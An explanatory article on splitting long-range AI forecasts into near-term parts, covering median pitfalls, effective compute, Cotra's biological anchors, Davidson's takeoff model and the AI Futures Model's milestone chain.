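# Splitting long-range technology forecasts into near-term parts

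## What it means to split a long-range forecast

A long-range technology forecast is an estimate, made years or decades ahead, of when a technology will reach some level of performance or how likely it is to do so by a given date. Splitting, or decomposing, such a forecast means estimating several nearer or narrower quantities and combining them by some rule into the distant one. Energy economists project carbon emissions this way, and intelligence analysts use versions of the method for political questions. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on it because the events they care about most have never happened, so there is no past frequency to use.

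A headline forecast is the single date, quantity or probability that people remember a forecast by. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a typical one, from a survey run in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, gave 2047.

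In that result, the median expert is the one in the middle when all the experts are ranked by their answers, and a median year is one that the event is as likely to come before as after. The years 2039, 2050 and 2065 are three points on a probability distribution, which describes how likely a forecaster thinks each possible outcome is. The 2050 figure is also a conditional forecast, meaning one that applies only if something else happens, in this case if AGI arrives before 2100. Someone who held exactly these views would multiply the 0.8 chance of AGI before 2100 by 0.5 to get a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and would put the chance by 2065 at 60%. The year by which that person thought AGI more likely than not would therefore be later than the headline year of 2050, but before 2065.

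Nobody can score this forecast soon. If 2039 passes without AGI, a forecaster who gave it a 25% chance by then has made no obvious mistake, and the 80% forecast can't be counted as a miss until the century ends. Even then, a single outcome would be weak evidence about whether 80% was a better estimate than 60%.

Arguing precisely about such a forecast is also hard, partly because its target is not fixed. In the body of the institute's text, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote instead defines it as a commercial system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote requires more skill and sets no limit on cost, so two panelists could expect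 the same future and still name different years. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in the dates given by the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress. Their documentation implied that the dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, but some of the forecasters had been leaving that possibility out. Since August 2026, their forecasts have been conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible.

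Even if two forecasters agree on definitions, their dates alone don't show why their forecasts differ. One who says 2035 and one who says 2060 may disagree about the supply of chips, about whether today's methods can work at all, or only about politics. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conditional Trees* that the questions that guide policy tend to be both distant and hard to specify, but that there are often nearer questions that are easier to settle and that remove some of the uncertainty about the distant one.

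### Drivers, segments and indicators

Forecasters can split a long-range forecast into drivers, segments or indicators. A driver is a quantity that helps cause the headline outcome and can be forecast separately, such as the computing power available for training AI. A segment is the stretch of time or progress between two milestones on the way to that outcome, such as the stretch from an AI that can do all of a company's programming to one that matches top experts in every field. An indicator is a near-term event whose outcome would change a forecaster's view of the headline outcome, whether or not the event helps cause it, just as a falling barometer indicates a storm without causing it.

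Whether a quantity is a driver or an indicator depends on how the forecaster uses it, and the same quantity can be both. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, the long-range question is whether climate change will kill or displace more than 2 billion people by 2100, and a good nearer-term question is what the average global temperature will be in 2040. That temperature is a driver in a climate model, but it is an indicator for someone who only wants to know how worried to be in 2040.

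The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes a similar split in different terms. It breaks a "strategic issue" into drivers and sub-drivers, and attaches to each of them "signals", meaning specific metrics or events that show how the driver is trending. It uses signals because forecasts lose accuracy the further out they reach, and the signals are close enough to forecast well. Analysts and subject experts then use their judgement to combine the answers into a product, which may be a dashboard, an index or a written summary. The three splits below use explicit formulas for this step.

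### A product of drivers

The cleanest example of a split into drivers comes from energy economics. The Kaya identity, which the Japanese economist Yoichi Kaya developed, breaks the world's carbon dioxide emissions into four factors:

emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × carbon per unit of energy

The Kaya identity is true by algebra, because population, income and energy each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator and cancel out. It is useful because demographers, economists and engineers already have separate evidence about its four factors. Suppose that over some period population grows by 10% and income per person by 50%, while energy per unit of income falls by 30% and carbon per unit of energy by 20%. Emissions then change by a factor of 1.1 × 1.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.92, which is a fall of about 8%. A critic who accepts the first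 three numbers but expects carbon per unit of energy to fall by only 10% gets a rise of about 4%. The forecaster and the critic then know that they disagree only about how fast the energy supply will become cleaner, and they can look at evidence from power stations.

AI forecasts use a similar product called effective compute, which is the amount of computation that goes into training a system multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If computation grows fourfold and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. Kaya's formula gives emissions, the quantity people want to know, but effective compute is only an input to what an AI can do. A forecaster therefore has to add a step, based on evidence or guesswork, to estimate ability from effective compute.

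The AI Futures Model uses two observable measures of AI ability as anchors for estimating how far away a milestone is. The first is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The research organisation METR measures it on software tasks. The second is coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers at an AI company. At an uplift of 2, a team gets through two days' programming in one. Estimates based on these measures are shaky. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the time horizon corresponding to full automation of coding is unknown, and that there may be no finite one. The model now gives most weight to uplift, partly because its target value is less uncertain.

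If an outcome requires both A and B, its probability is P(A) × P(B|A), where P(B|A), read "the probability of B given A", is the chance of B if A has happened. People often leave out the condition and multiply the stand-alone probabilities of A and B. That is correct only if A and B are independent, meaning that learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. For example, suppose two steps each have a 50% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance of both is 25%. If they are correlated, and the second becomes 80% likely once the first has happened, the chance of both is 40%.

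*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies the probabilities of a series of necessary steps. A reader objected that two of these steps, a drop in the cost of running AGI below $25 an hour and a massive expansion of chip and power production, were strongly correlated. The reply was that they were "massively" correlated, so the essay's 46% for chip production already assumed the earlier steps had succeeded, and a stand-alone estimate would have been much lower. This answers the objection as far as the formula is concerned, but it is harder to say whether people can really imagine a world where the earlier steps have succeeded and raise their estimates enough. Errors in the separate factors may also cancel or add up, depending on how they are correlated.

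### A sum of waiting times

Splitting by segments replaces one long wait with several shorter ones. If T1 is the time from now to the first milestone, T2 the time from the first to the second, and so on, then

total wait = T1 + T2 + ... + Tn

This looks too simple to go wrong, and yet there is a trap in it. Forecasters usually state medians, and medians do not add.

Bernhardsson (2019), in *Why software projects take longer than you think*, gives an example from programming. A developer estimates that a task will take one week, but it is equally likely to take half a week, one week or two weeks. The median is one week, as the developer estimated, but the average is about 1.17 weeks, because an overrun can add a whole week while finishing early saves only half a week. Bernhardsson suspects that developers are decent at estimating medians, and that projects run late because the average is what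 matters for planning.

If two such tasks are done one after the other and their durations are independent, there are nine equally likely combinations, with totals of 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3, 3 and 4 weeks. The median total is 2.5 weeks, although each task has a median of one week.

The same thing happens with waits between milestones. Suppose there are two, independent of each other, each with a median of 2 years, and each following an exponential distribution. That is the pattern for an event whose chance of happening in the next month stays the same however long people have already waited: half of such waits end within 2 years, three quarters within 4, seven eighths within 6. The few very long waits pull the average up to about 2.9 years. The chance that both waits are over by year t is

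1 − e^(−λt) × (1 + λt), with λ = ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 per year

At t = 4, the sum of the two medians, this is only 40%. It reaches 50% at about 4.8 years, which is the true median of the total. The difference grows with more segments: five such waits have a median total of about 13.5 years, but their medians add up to 10. A forecaster who adds up plausible median gaps between milestones will therefore tend to predict too early a date, even if every median is right. Averages, unlike medians, can be added even when the segment lengths are correlated. It is safer to draw a random length for each segment from its distribution, add up the draws, repeat this thousands of times and take the median total.

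Correlation also changes the answer here. If one obstacle determines both waits, so that a slow first segment always comes with an equally slow second one, the medians do add, and the total has a median of exactly 4 years. But long delays become more likely, with a one-in-ten chance that the total exceeds 13 years, compared with 11 years when the waits are independent.

Subtracting one median date from another is also an unreliable way to estimate the time between two milestones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert forecast was 2030 for an AI reaching an 80% time horizon of eight hours and 2050 for AGI. Experts may expect twenty years between the two, but the medians don't establish that, because the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other, and the 2050 date applies only if AGI comes before 2100.

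### A weighted average over an indicator

An indicator need not lie on the path to the outcome at all. Call the headline outcome U and the indicator C. Then

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

The forecaster estimates U in the world where C happens and in the world where it does not, then weights the two estimates by how likely each world is. The formula holds for any event C, and C does not have to cause anything. McCaslin and colleagues, who built trees of such questions about the risk of human extinction from AI, did not restrict their interviewees to causal links.

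*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes an expert who first puts P(U) at 10% without much thought, then considers a related event, C, and the probability of U with and without it, and calculates 13%. For example, a 25% chance of C, a 28% chance of U if C happens, and an 8% chance of U if it does not would give this result, since 0.25 × 0.28 + 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.13. The exercise reveals an inconsistency between the expert's snap judgement and more considered ones, without adding new information about the world. The expert then has to decide which of them to give up, and it need not be the snap judgement.

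Splitting a forecast also reveals differences that the headline number hides. Suppose a second forecaster also arrives at 13%, but from a 50% chance of C, a 20% chance of U if C happens, and a 6% chance of U if it doesn't. The two forecasters agree on the headline question but give very different probabilities for C. If C happens, they will also disagree about U, at 28% and 20%.

The formula holds even if knowing the indicator would not change anyone's forecast, in which case P(U|C) equals P(U|not C). The method therefore depends on the choice of near-term question. The Forecasting Research Institute measures how useful a question is by its value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn about the headline outcome from the answer.

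### Three approaches and four disputes

People who forecast AI agree on the formulas but disagree about which to rely on and how many parts to have. The AI Futures Model is the main attempt to model the causes. It calculates dates for milestones from computing power, human labour and the effect of AI on AI research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses few parts. METR found that the larger model's conclusions still hold after a good deal of simplification, and that two uncertainties matter most: how to measure progress in algorithms, and how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can automate. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed experts about what would change their minds, aiming to draw revealing questions from the answers rather than model the whole path.

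There are four disputes between these approaches. The most basic is whether splitting a forecast reduces error, since each new part adds some evidence but also another number that could be wrong. The second is how to check the parts. They come due one at a time, often after the forecaster has revised the model they belonged to, and it is not obvious what counts as a correct forecast. The third is whether accuracy on the early parts is any reason to trust the distant total. The fourth is which parts people agree on when their headline dates are decades apart, and whether events in the next few years could bring those dates closer together.

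## Forecasts built from compute, spending and software efficiency

Forecasters who work with effective compute usually split its computation, or "compute", into two further drivers: how much developers spend and how much compute a dollar buys. They count compute in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, multiplies these two by software efficiency:

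effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

As with the Kaya identity, the best argument for this split is that every factor has its own data, limits and experts. Chip engineers have decades of price records. Economists can work out when a training run would cost more than any company or government could pay. Machine-learning researchers can retrain an old system with new methods and measure how much compute they save. Someone who just extends a curve of past AI performance can't use any of this evidence.

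A change in one trend also changes the total. Suppose that spending doubles every two years, while chip prices halve and software efficiency doubles every two and a half years. Effective compute then grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a millionfold increase takes about 15 years. If chips stopped getting cheaper, the same increase would take about 22 years.

A reviewer of *Draft report on AI timelines*, the 2020 post in which Ajeya Cotra shared the best-known forecast of this kind, compared her framework to a climate model. The reviewer ranks modelling the causes of climate change above extending the temperature record, listing things that might push temperatures up or down, or polling people with related credentials. Critics can also adapt Cotra's model to their own views. For example, someone who thinks that a shortage of data will hold AI back can enter a much higher requirement and replace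 the efficiency trend with a trend in data gathering. The reviewer therefore wanted forecasters to start from a modified version of the model instead of averaging its date with dates from other methods. But because the model works with either assumption, forecasters can't use it to find out whether compute or data is the real constraint, and need to know that beforehand.

### Cotra's biological anchors

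*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when an AI project could afford to train a model that counts as transformative AI (TAI), meaning that large numbers of running copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

The research institute Epoch AI summarized the report in 2022 and listed her reasons for concentrating on compute. Many of the methods behind recent AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute to run them. Compute is also much easier to measure than data or ideas. She therefore asks how much compute a transformative model would need with the software of 2020, and when somebody could pay for it.

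To estimate the compute requirement, she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much compute had gone into "training" it. That question has no single answer, so she used six anchors and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Central estimate, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
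| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network as fast as the brain, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after weeks to years | 10^37 | 20% |
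| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% covers the chance that every anchor is far too low. Parameters are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts.

For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. The lifetime anchor gets the lowest weight because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency, and because it implies that game-playing systems that already existed had a good chance of being transformative. The two anchors differ by a factor of 10^13.

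For the neural network anchors, which carry 65% of the weight, Cotra used a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. She centred it on 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for a cruder design than the brain's. P is the number of parameters. She put it at about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain, by assuming the same ratio of computation to parameters as in existing networks. H is the effective horizon length, or how many subjective seconds must pass before anyone can tell whether a change made the model better or worse. K × P^α is the number of horizons the model has to learn from. K and α come from experiments on how the amount of data a network needs grows with its size.

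With a horizon of 30 seconds and about 3 × 10^14 horizons to learn from, the product is roughly 10^16 × 30 × 3 × 10^14, or 10^32 FLOP. This is the short-horizon figure in the table. The formula multiplies by H, so a horizon of eight hours instead of 30 seconds raises the requirement about a thousandfold.

Cotra named H as her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Her example of short-horizon work is answering customer-service calls, because a model learns to write sensible English almost word by word and the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said. Her argument for long horizons is that changing the world may take abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting years, so training might need equally slow feedback.

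To find out when somebody could pay, she projected the three drivers from 2025, starting with a largest training run of $1 billion and 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI gives her assumptions:

- Spending on the largest run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a ceiling she took from past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.
- The price of compute halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after a millionfold fall.
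- Software efficiency doubles every two to three years, up to a cap that depends on the anchor.

A rough calculation for 2050 combines these estimates. Spending reaches about $200 billion around 2040, then grows only with the economy, at 3% a year, to about $270 billion. A dollar buys about 1,000 times as much compute as in 2025, so the largest run uses about 10^32 FLOP. If efficiency doubles every 2.5 years from 2020 and never reaches its cap, each FLOP does the work of about 4,000 in 2020, and the run equals roughly 4 × 10^35 FLOP by 2020 standards. That is more than the central estimates of four anchors, whose weights add up to 60%. Her full calculation, which spreads each anchor over a wide range and caps efficiency, gives a probability of about 47% for 2050.

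The complete distribution has a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She also thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, since regulation or another bottleneck could cause delay, and too low for late dates, since researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

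### Letting AI speed up its own development

In Cotra's model, the drivers improve at the same rate however capable AI becomes. Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model to remove that simplification. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they tried.

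Davidson estimated the time between the two levels of AI from the gap in effective compute between them and the speed at which it would be crossed. The evidence on the size of the gap is thin. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model of 2020, took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size, or about 10^5, might cover the gap. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence in humans and chimpanzees suggest only about 10^2. If the first 20% of tasks needs horizons of seconds but the rest needs horizons of months, the gap is above 10^5. His best guess was 10^4, with anything from 10 to 10^8 plausible.

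The speed depends first on human investment. Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" when AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. The share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run would then triple every year until it hit a limit, and spending on chip research would double about every four years. On these assumptions, effective compute grows about threefold a year, and crossing a gap of 10^4 takes about eight years. A more careful simulation with extra bottlenecks gives 12 years.

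Automation is what shortens this. The model divides research, and the rest of the economy, into many tasks. If AI takes over a share x of them, people can concentrate on the others, and output rises by a factor of at least

1 / (1 − x)

Output can rise further because AIs will soon outnumber the people they replaced, but the tasks that still need people limit the gain. Under Davidson's best guess for the strength of this limit, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f)³, where f is the share of tasks automated. Automating half the tasks therefore raises output between twofold and eightfold, and automating a fifth of them raises it between 1.25-fold and about twofold. The same formula applies to research. Faster research improves chips and software, and a richer economy pays for larger training runs. Both raise effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks. Laboratory equipment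 and the compute for experiments limit the process, since more AI workers are no substitute for either.

With this feedback, Davidson's best-guess scenario takes about five years instead of 12. He then ran the model many times with randomly drawn inputs and got a median of 2.9 years, with 80% of the results between 0.8 and 12.5. Part of the fall from five years to three comes from dependence between his inputs. If AGI needs little compute in total, the gap between 20% and 100% automation can't be large, so few draws combine a low requirement with a large gap. His personal estimate had almost the same median but a wider range, from 0.3 to 20 years, because the model leaves out sudden jumps in ability and delays in putting AI to work.

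Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's model. Both models used the same distribution for the compute that AGI would need, so the whole difference came from the drivers.

Davidson still had to assume how fast investment would rise. GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which researchers at Epoch published in 2025, calculates it instead. GATE combines a compute-based model of AI development with models of task automation and economic growth. Investors in the growth model weigh spending on AI against consumption today and pay extra to expand quickly, so spending on compute rises if they expect automation to be profitable. The forecast therefore depends on assumptions about how investors behave, and real investors may be more cautious or more excitable than the model assumes.

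### What the growth rates look like now

The biggest revision since then has been to software efficiency. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the old assumptions with Epoch's projections and its figures for 2020 to 2025. It puts efficiency growth at 3.0-fold a year, whereas Cotra had assumed about 1.3-fold. Physical training compute grows 3.6-fold a year in the same figures, so effective compute grows more than tenfold. According to the post, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Cotra's own rates after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5-fold. With the newer, faster rates, Davidson's model puts AGI around 2030.

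Cotra's low figure came mainly from one experiment. Hernandez and Brown retrained image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 and found that the compute needed to match the 2012 result had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two or three years, because researchers could aim directly at the image benchmark but not at a transformative model that did not yet exist. She warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and expected many readers to change the number. According to the post, she should have shortened the halving time instead, because image recognition was an easy task with most of the gains already made, while the hardest tasks still had plenty of room for improvement.

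Current estimates of growth in software efficiency range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things. One forecaster may count only better designs and training methods. Another may compare the compute that two developers needed to reach the same level a year apart, which also includes gains from cleaner data and from whatever the later developer learned by copying the earlier system. Neither measure is wrong, but a forecaster who uses the higher figure and adds a separate allowance for better data counts the gains from data twice.

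Estimates of growth in physical compute are closer together. Epoch's earlier count of training runs from 2010 to 2024 gave fourfold to fivefold growth a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the figures above. Sources agree less on how to divide that growth among its causes. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that both older models' forecasts of price and spending were close. But Cotra's annual growth rates for FLOP per dollar and spending, 1.3-fold and 1.4-fold, multiply to only about 1.9-fold. Longer training runs, which neither model included, would have to explain nearly half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Davidson expected FLOP per dollar to double every three years at first, a little slower than Cotra did, and then to grow faster as research spending increased.

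Other people can estimate these inputs without having a view on AGI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting contest held in 2022, superforecasters answered questions about chip prices, spending on training and algorithmic efficiency. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their answers with Cotra's. Cotra spread the compute requirement over many orders of magnitude but entered the price and efficiency trends as single values. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research thought she should have used distributions for these trends too, and that the single values made the model overconfident.

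### How long it takes to close a gap

An invented case shows how much each uncertainty matters. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, and that AGI needs a million times the effective compute of today's largest training run. If both rates stay constant, the time to close a gap G is

years = ln G / ln(compute growth × efficiency growth)

At 15-fold growth a year, a millionfold increase takes ln(1,000,000) / ln(15), or 13.8 / 2.71, which is about 5.1 years. If efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold, it takes 4.1 years. At Epoch's rates of 3.6-fold and 3-fold a year, it takes 5.8 years.

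The size of the gap affects the forecast more than efficiency growth does. At the original rates, a gap of 10^3 closes in 2.6 years and one of 10^10 in 8.5, a difference of almost six years. Raising efficiency growth from 3-fold to 60-fold shortens the wait for a millionfold gap by less than three years. Growth rates can be estimated from past data, but nobody has measured the compute that AGI would need. Cotra's lowest and highest anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, compared with seven for the gaps used here.

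Errors in growth rates still matter, most of all when growth is slow. At Cotra's growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the same gaps of 10^3 and 10^10 take about 8 and 26 years to close.

The formula also assumes that no input runs out. In 5.1 years of fivefold annual growth, physical compute rises about 3,700-fold. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year and training runs get no longer, the cost of a run would rise from $1 billion to about $900 billion, close to Davidson's ceiling of 1% of world GDP. Closing a gap of 10^10 in 8.5 years would take a run costing about $80 trillion. The 8.5 years is therefore an underestimate, unless software improves faster or AI has already made the economy much larger. A forecaster can see this problem only by dividing effective compute into spending, prices and efficiency.

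### Objections to the requirement and to the single number

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected Cotra's whole method, partly because he saw no reason to trust the anchors. The evolution anchor is the easiest to criticize. It mostly counts computation in the nervous systems of worms, and it is hard to see why that should bear on how much compute an AI developer will need.

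*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that the extremes cancel out. The model's estimates barely change if the only anchor left is the human brain with a horizon of hours to days. This is a good defence of the average, but it doesn't support the central anchor itself. A brain-sized network might need far less or far more compute than Cotra's formula implies, and removing the extreme anchors does not show which.

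Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of Yudkowsky's critique attacks assumptions the report explicitly does not make, about how people will develop transformative AI and how closely the compute estimates should determine overall timelines. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting limits on when AI will arrive. Epoch AI describes the estimate as a soft upper bound. Training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force way to get transformative AI, so if such training will be affordable by some date, cleverer methods may well produce it earlier.

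Yudkowsky had argued similarly against the forecast. If current methods would not succeed until the 2050s, he expected people to discover better ones before then, and if they succeeded sooner, the date was too late. His argument is compatible with treating 2050 as a soft upper bound but not as a median, because a median of 2050 means that later dates are as likely as earlier ones. Even the upper bound depends on the assumption that some amount of compute would have been enough with the methods of 2020.

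Effective compute treats every software improvement as equivalent to buying more chips, which leads to the objection that a single number can't represent capability. Yudkowsky expected a change of method that would not be equivalent to more chips, just as no budget could have bought an aeroplane in 1900, though one could in 1920. Davidson lists the same assumption among his model's limitations, along with its failure to treat data and training environments as separate inputs. He adds that the model can estimate when AI could automate 30% of research, but not when AI will be superhuman at persuasion or aware of its own situation. Two systems with equal effective compute could differ on both.

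*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the post-mortem of February 2026, found no change of method on the scale Yudkowsky had described. The relation between compute and performance had mostly held, though it shifted in 2024, when developers began to let models compute for longer while answering, instead of only during training. The post-mortem considers this shift too small to explain the errors in Cotra's model, given how many orders of magnitude are involved. But her formula counts only training compute, so a forecaster using it could have had every input right and still missed the improvement. The AI Futures Model's two anchors, time horizon and coding uplift, partly avoid this problem because they measure improvement from any source.

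## Forecasts built from a chain of milestones

A forecaster who starts from compute has to estimate how much of it AGI would need, which nobody has measured. It may be easier to pick a milestone much closer to what AI can do today, estimate its date from current trends, and then estimate how long each later milestone would take to follow. The fullest current example is AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which the group revised in August 2026.

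The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting organisation best known for AI 2027, its April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes far more capable than people during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and, since August, Brendan Halstead each choose ranges for the model's inputs and run many simulations to get their own dates. Some inputs come from data, but the group describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

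The model has five milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | All of an AI company's coding. Using 5% of the company's compute, it gets as much done alone as the human coders would without AI. |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | All of the company's AI research. It also chooses and interprets experiments as well as the best human researcher there. |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | The same work, but it is ahead of the best researcher by twice as much as the best is ahead of the median. |
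| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually every cognitive task, at least as well as top human experts. |
| Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | Virtually every cognitive task. It is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional. |

The last two milestones concern ability in general, which the model estimates only very roughly from research ability.

For AI 2027, the group had forecast takeoff, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence, by adding up the waiting times between milestones. The forecasters guessed how long today's researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI, then shortened that time according to how much AI would speed them up. The newer model uses the same equations for the whole path, and its milestones are points that a simulated AI company passes. The group divides the path into three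 stages because different parts of the equations matter at different points.

### From today to the Automated Coder

The model calculates the growth of effective compute instead of assuming it. Training compute follows a projection of what the leading company will have. Software efficiency improves through research, following an equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of software efficiency ∝ research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

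The exponent β sets how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Research effort is the rate at which the company runs experiments multiplied by its skill in choosing them. Running experiments takes both coding and compute.

In the first stage, AI contributes to research mainly by writing code. In the model, coding speed rises with roughly the square root of the number of coders, so a company with four times as many coders codes about twice as fast. A shortage of compute for experiments then limits how much faster coding speeds up research. Even unlimited coding labour would speed up research by only a finite factor, for which the forecasters' 90% range is 2 to about 200. The pace before the Automated Coder therefore depends heavily on how fast the company adds compute and researchers. Either could slow down if chips, electricity, investment or recruits run short.

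A large revision in December 2025 came from this part of the model. With Lifland's median inputs, the forecast for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 in the group's older model to December 2031 in the new one. According to the AI Futures Project, about two of the five years came from assuming that AI assistance has a smaller effect, and about one each came from projecting slower growth in compute and staff, counting the compute that experiments need, and changing other inputs.

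The older model contained a bug that exaggerated the help from early AIs. It also implied that if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In the equation above, the benefit of a single doubling in research effort wears off. If β is about 0.3, growth returns to its old rate once software is roughly nine times as efficient. The forecasters say these corrections changed their views more than new evidence about AI did.

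### From automated coding to automated research

Once AI does all the coding, a company can build almost any experiment it can think of, but it can't run them all. How much it gains from each experiment depends on "research taste", the group's term for skill in setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them.

In the December model, the best human researchers get about 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. AI taste improves with effective compute, and AIs replace the researchers they outperform. The company's taste is the average over the remaining researchers, human and AI. This average rises slowly while AIs replace only the weakest people, then faster as they overtake the rest. Once an AI matches the best researcher, further improvement in its taste raises the whole company's taste.

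This stage is short if AIs already have good taste when they finish automating coding, if their taste is improving quickly, or if automated coding has sped up research a lot. The group has little direct evidence on the first two. It estimated how quickly taste improves from how quickly AIs had passed through the human range on other measures.

In August, the AI Futures Project also used an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research. In preliminary results, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste on tasks whose results can be verified. Lifland then raised his estimate of how fast taste improves and increased his estimate of the best researchers' advantage from 3.7-fold to fourfold. Choosing well among tasks with checkable answers may be easier than choosing a research programme, so the evaluation could overstate how close AI is to the second milestone.

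### From automated research to superintelligence

Once AIs do all the research, a company can't speed it up by replacing more people. More coding help also matters less and less, because compute for experiments is scarce. The remaining ways to speed up research are more compute and better research taste.

To see what taste can do alone, suppose that the company gets no more chips and no better at coding. Each time software efficiency doubles, research taste improves by a factor of 2^m, but a given amount of research effort achieves less by a factor of 2^β. Each doubling of research speed then takes

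b = 2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. If m is larger than β, then b is below 1 and the doublings come faster and faster until they approach the limits of intelligence. The group calls this a taste-only singularity. If m is smaller, progress from taste alone slows down.

Lifland's median values in December were about 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, which makes b about 1.2. If the first doubling took six months, the first four would take about 32 months. With the older model's b of about 0.7, the same four doublings would take 15 months, and without a physical limit, infinitely many would occur within 20 months. A modest change in how fast taste improves can therefore determine whether progress explodes or slows down.

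In Lifland's December simulations, b was below 1 in 38% of cases. It was at least as low as in the older model in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those where the superhuman coder arrived in 2027. Early arrival and fast takeoff are correlated partly because some inputs strengthen the effect of automation both before and after the milestone, and partly because the group specified that coding and taste improve at related rates. Kokotajlo isn't sure this correlation is right, because if automated coding comes late, companies will have built up vast amounts of compute, and takeoff might be extremely fast.

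Without a taste-only singularity, a company can still reach superintelligence with more chips, though it may take many years. The December model, with Lifland's inputs, gave a 26% chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three. In August, the group added a step it had left out, in which a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from a discovery about software. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

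Forecasts of later milestones in the chain rest on less evidence. Kokotajlo trusts the model's takeoff forecast less than its date for automated coding. He wrote in December that near-term data would be of little help in predicting takeoff, because the main dispute is over how to model it.

### Three anchors for the Automated Coder

The model predicts the date of the first milestone from the amount of effective compute required to reach it. In December, the forecasters estimated that amount from the time horizon. In August, they added coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company. They now run the model separately with each of the three anchors and combine the results in a weighted mixture.

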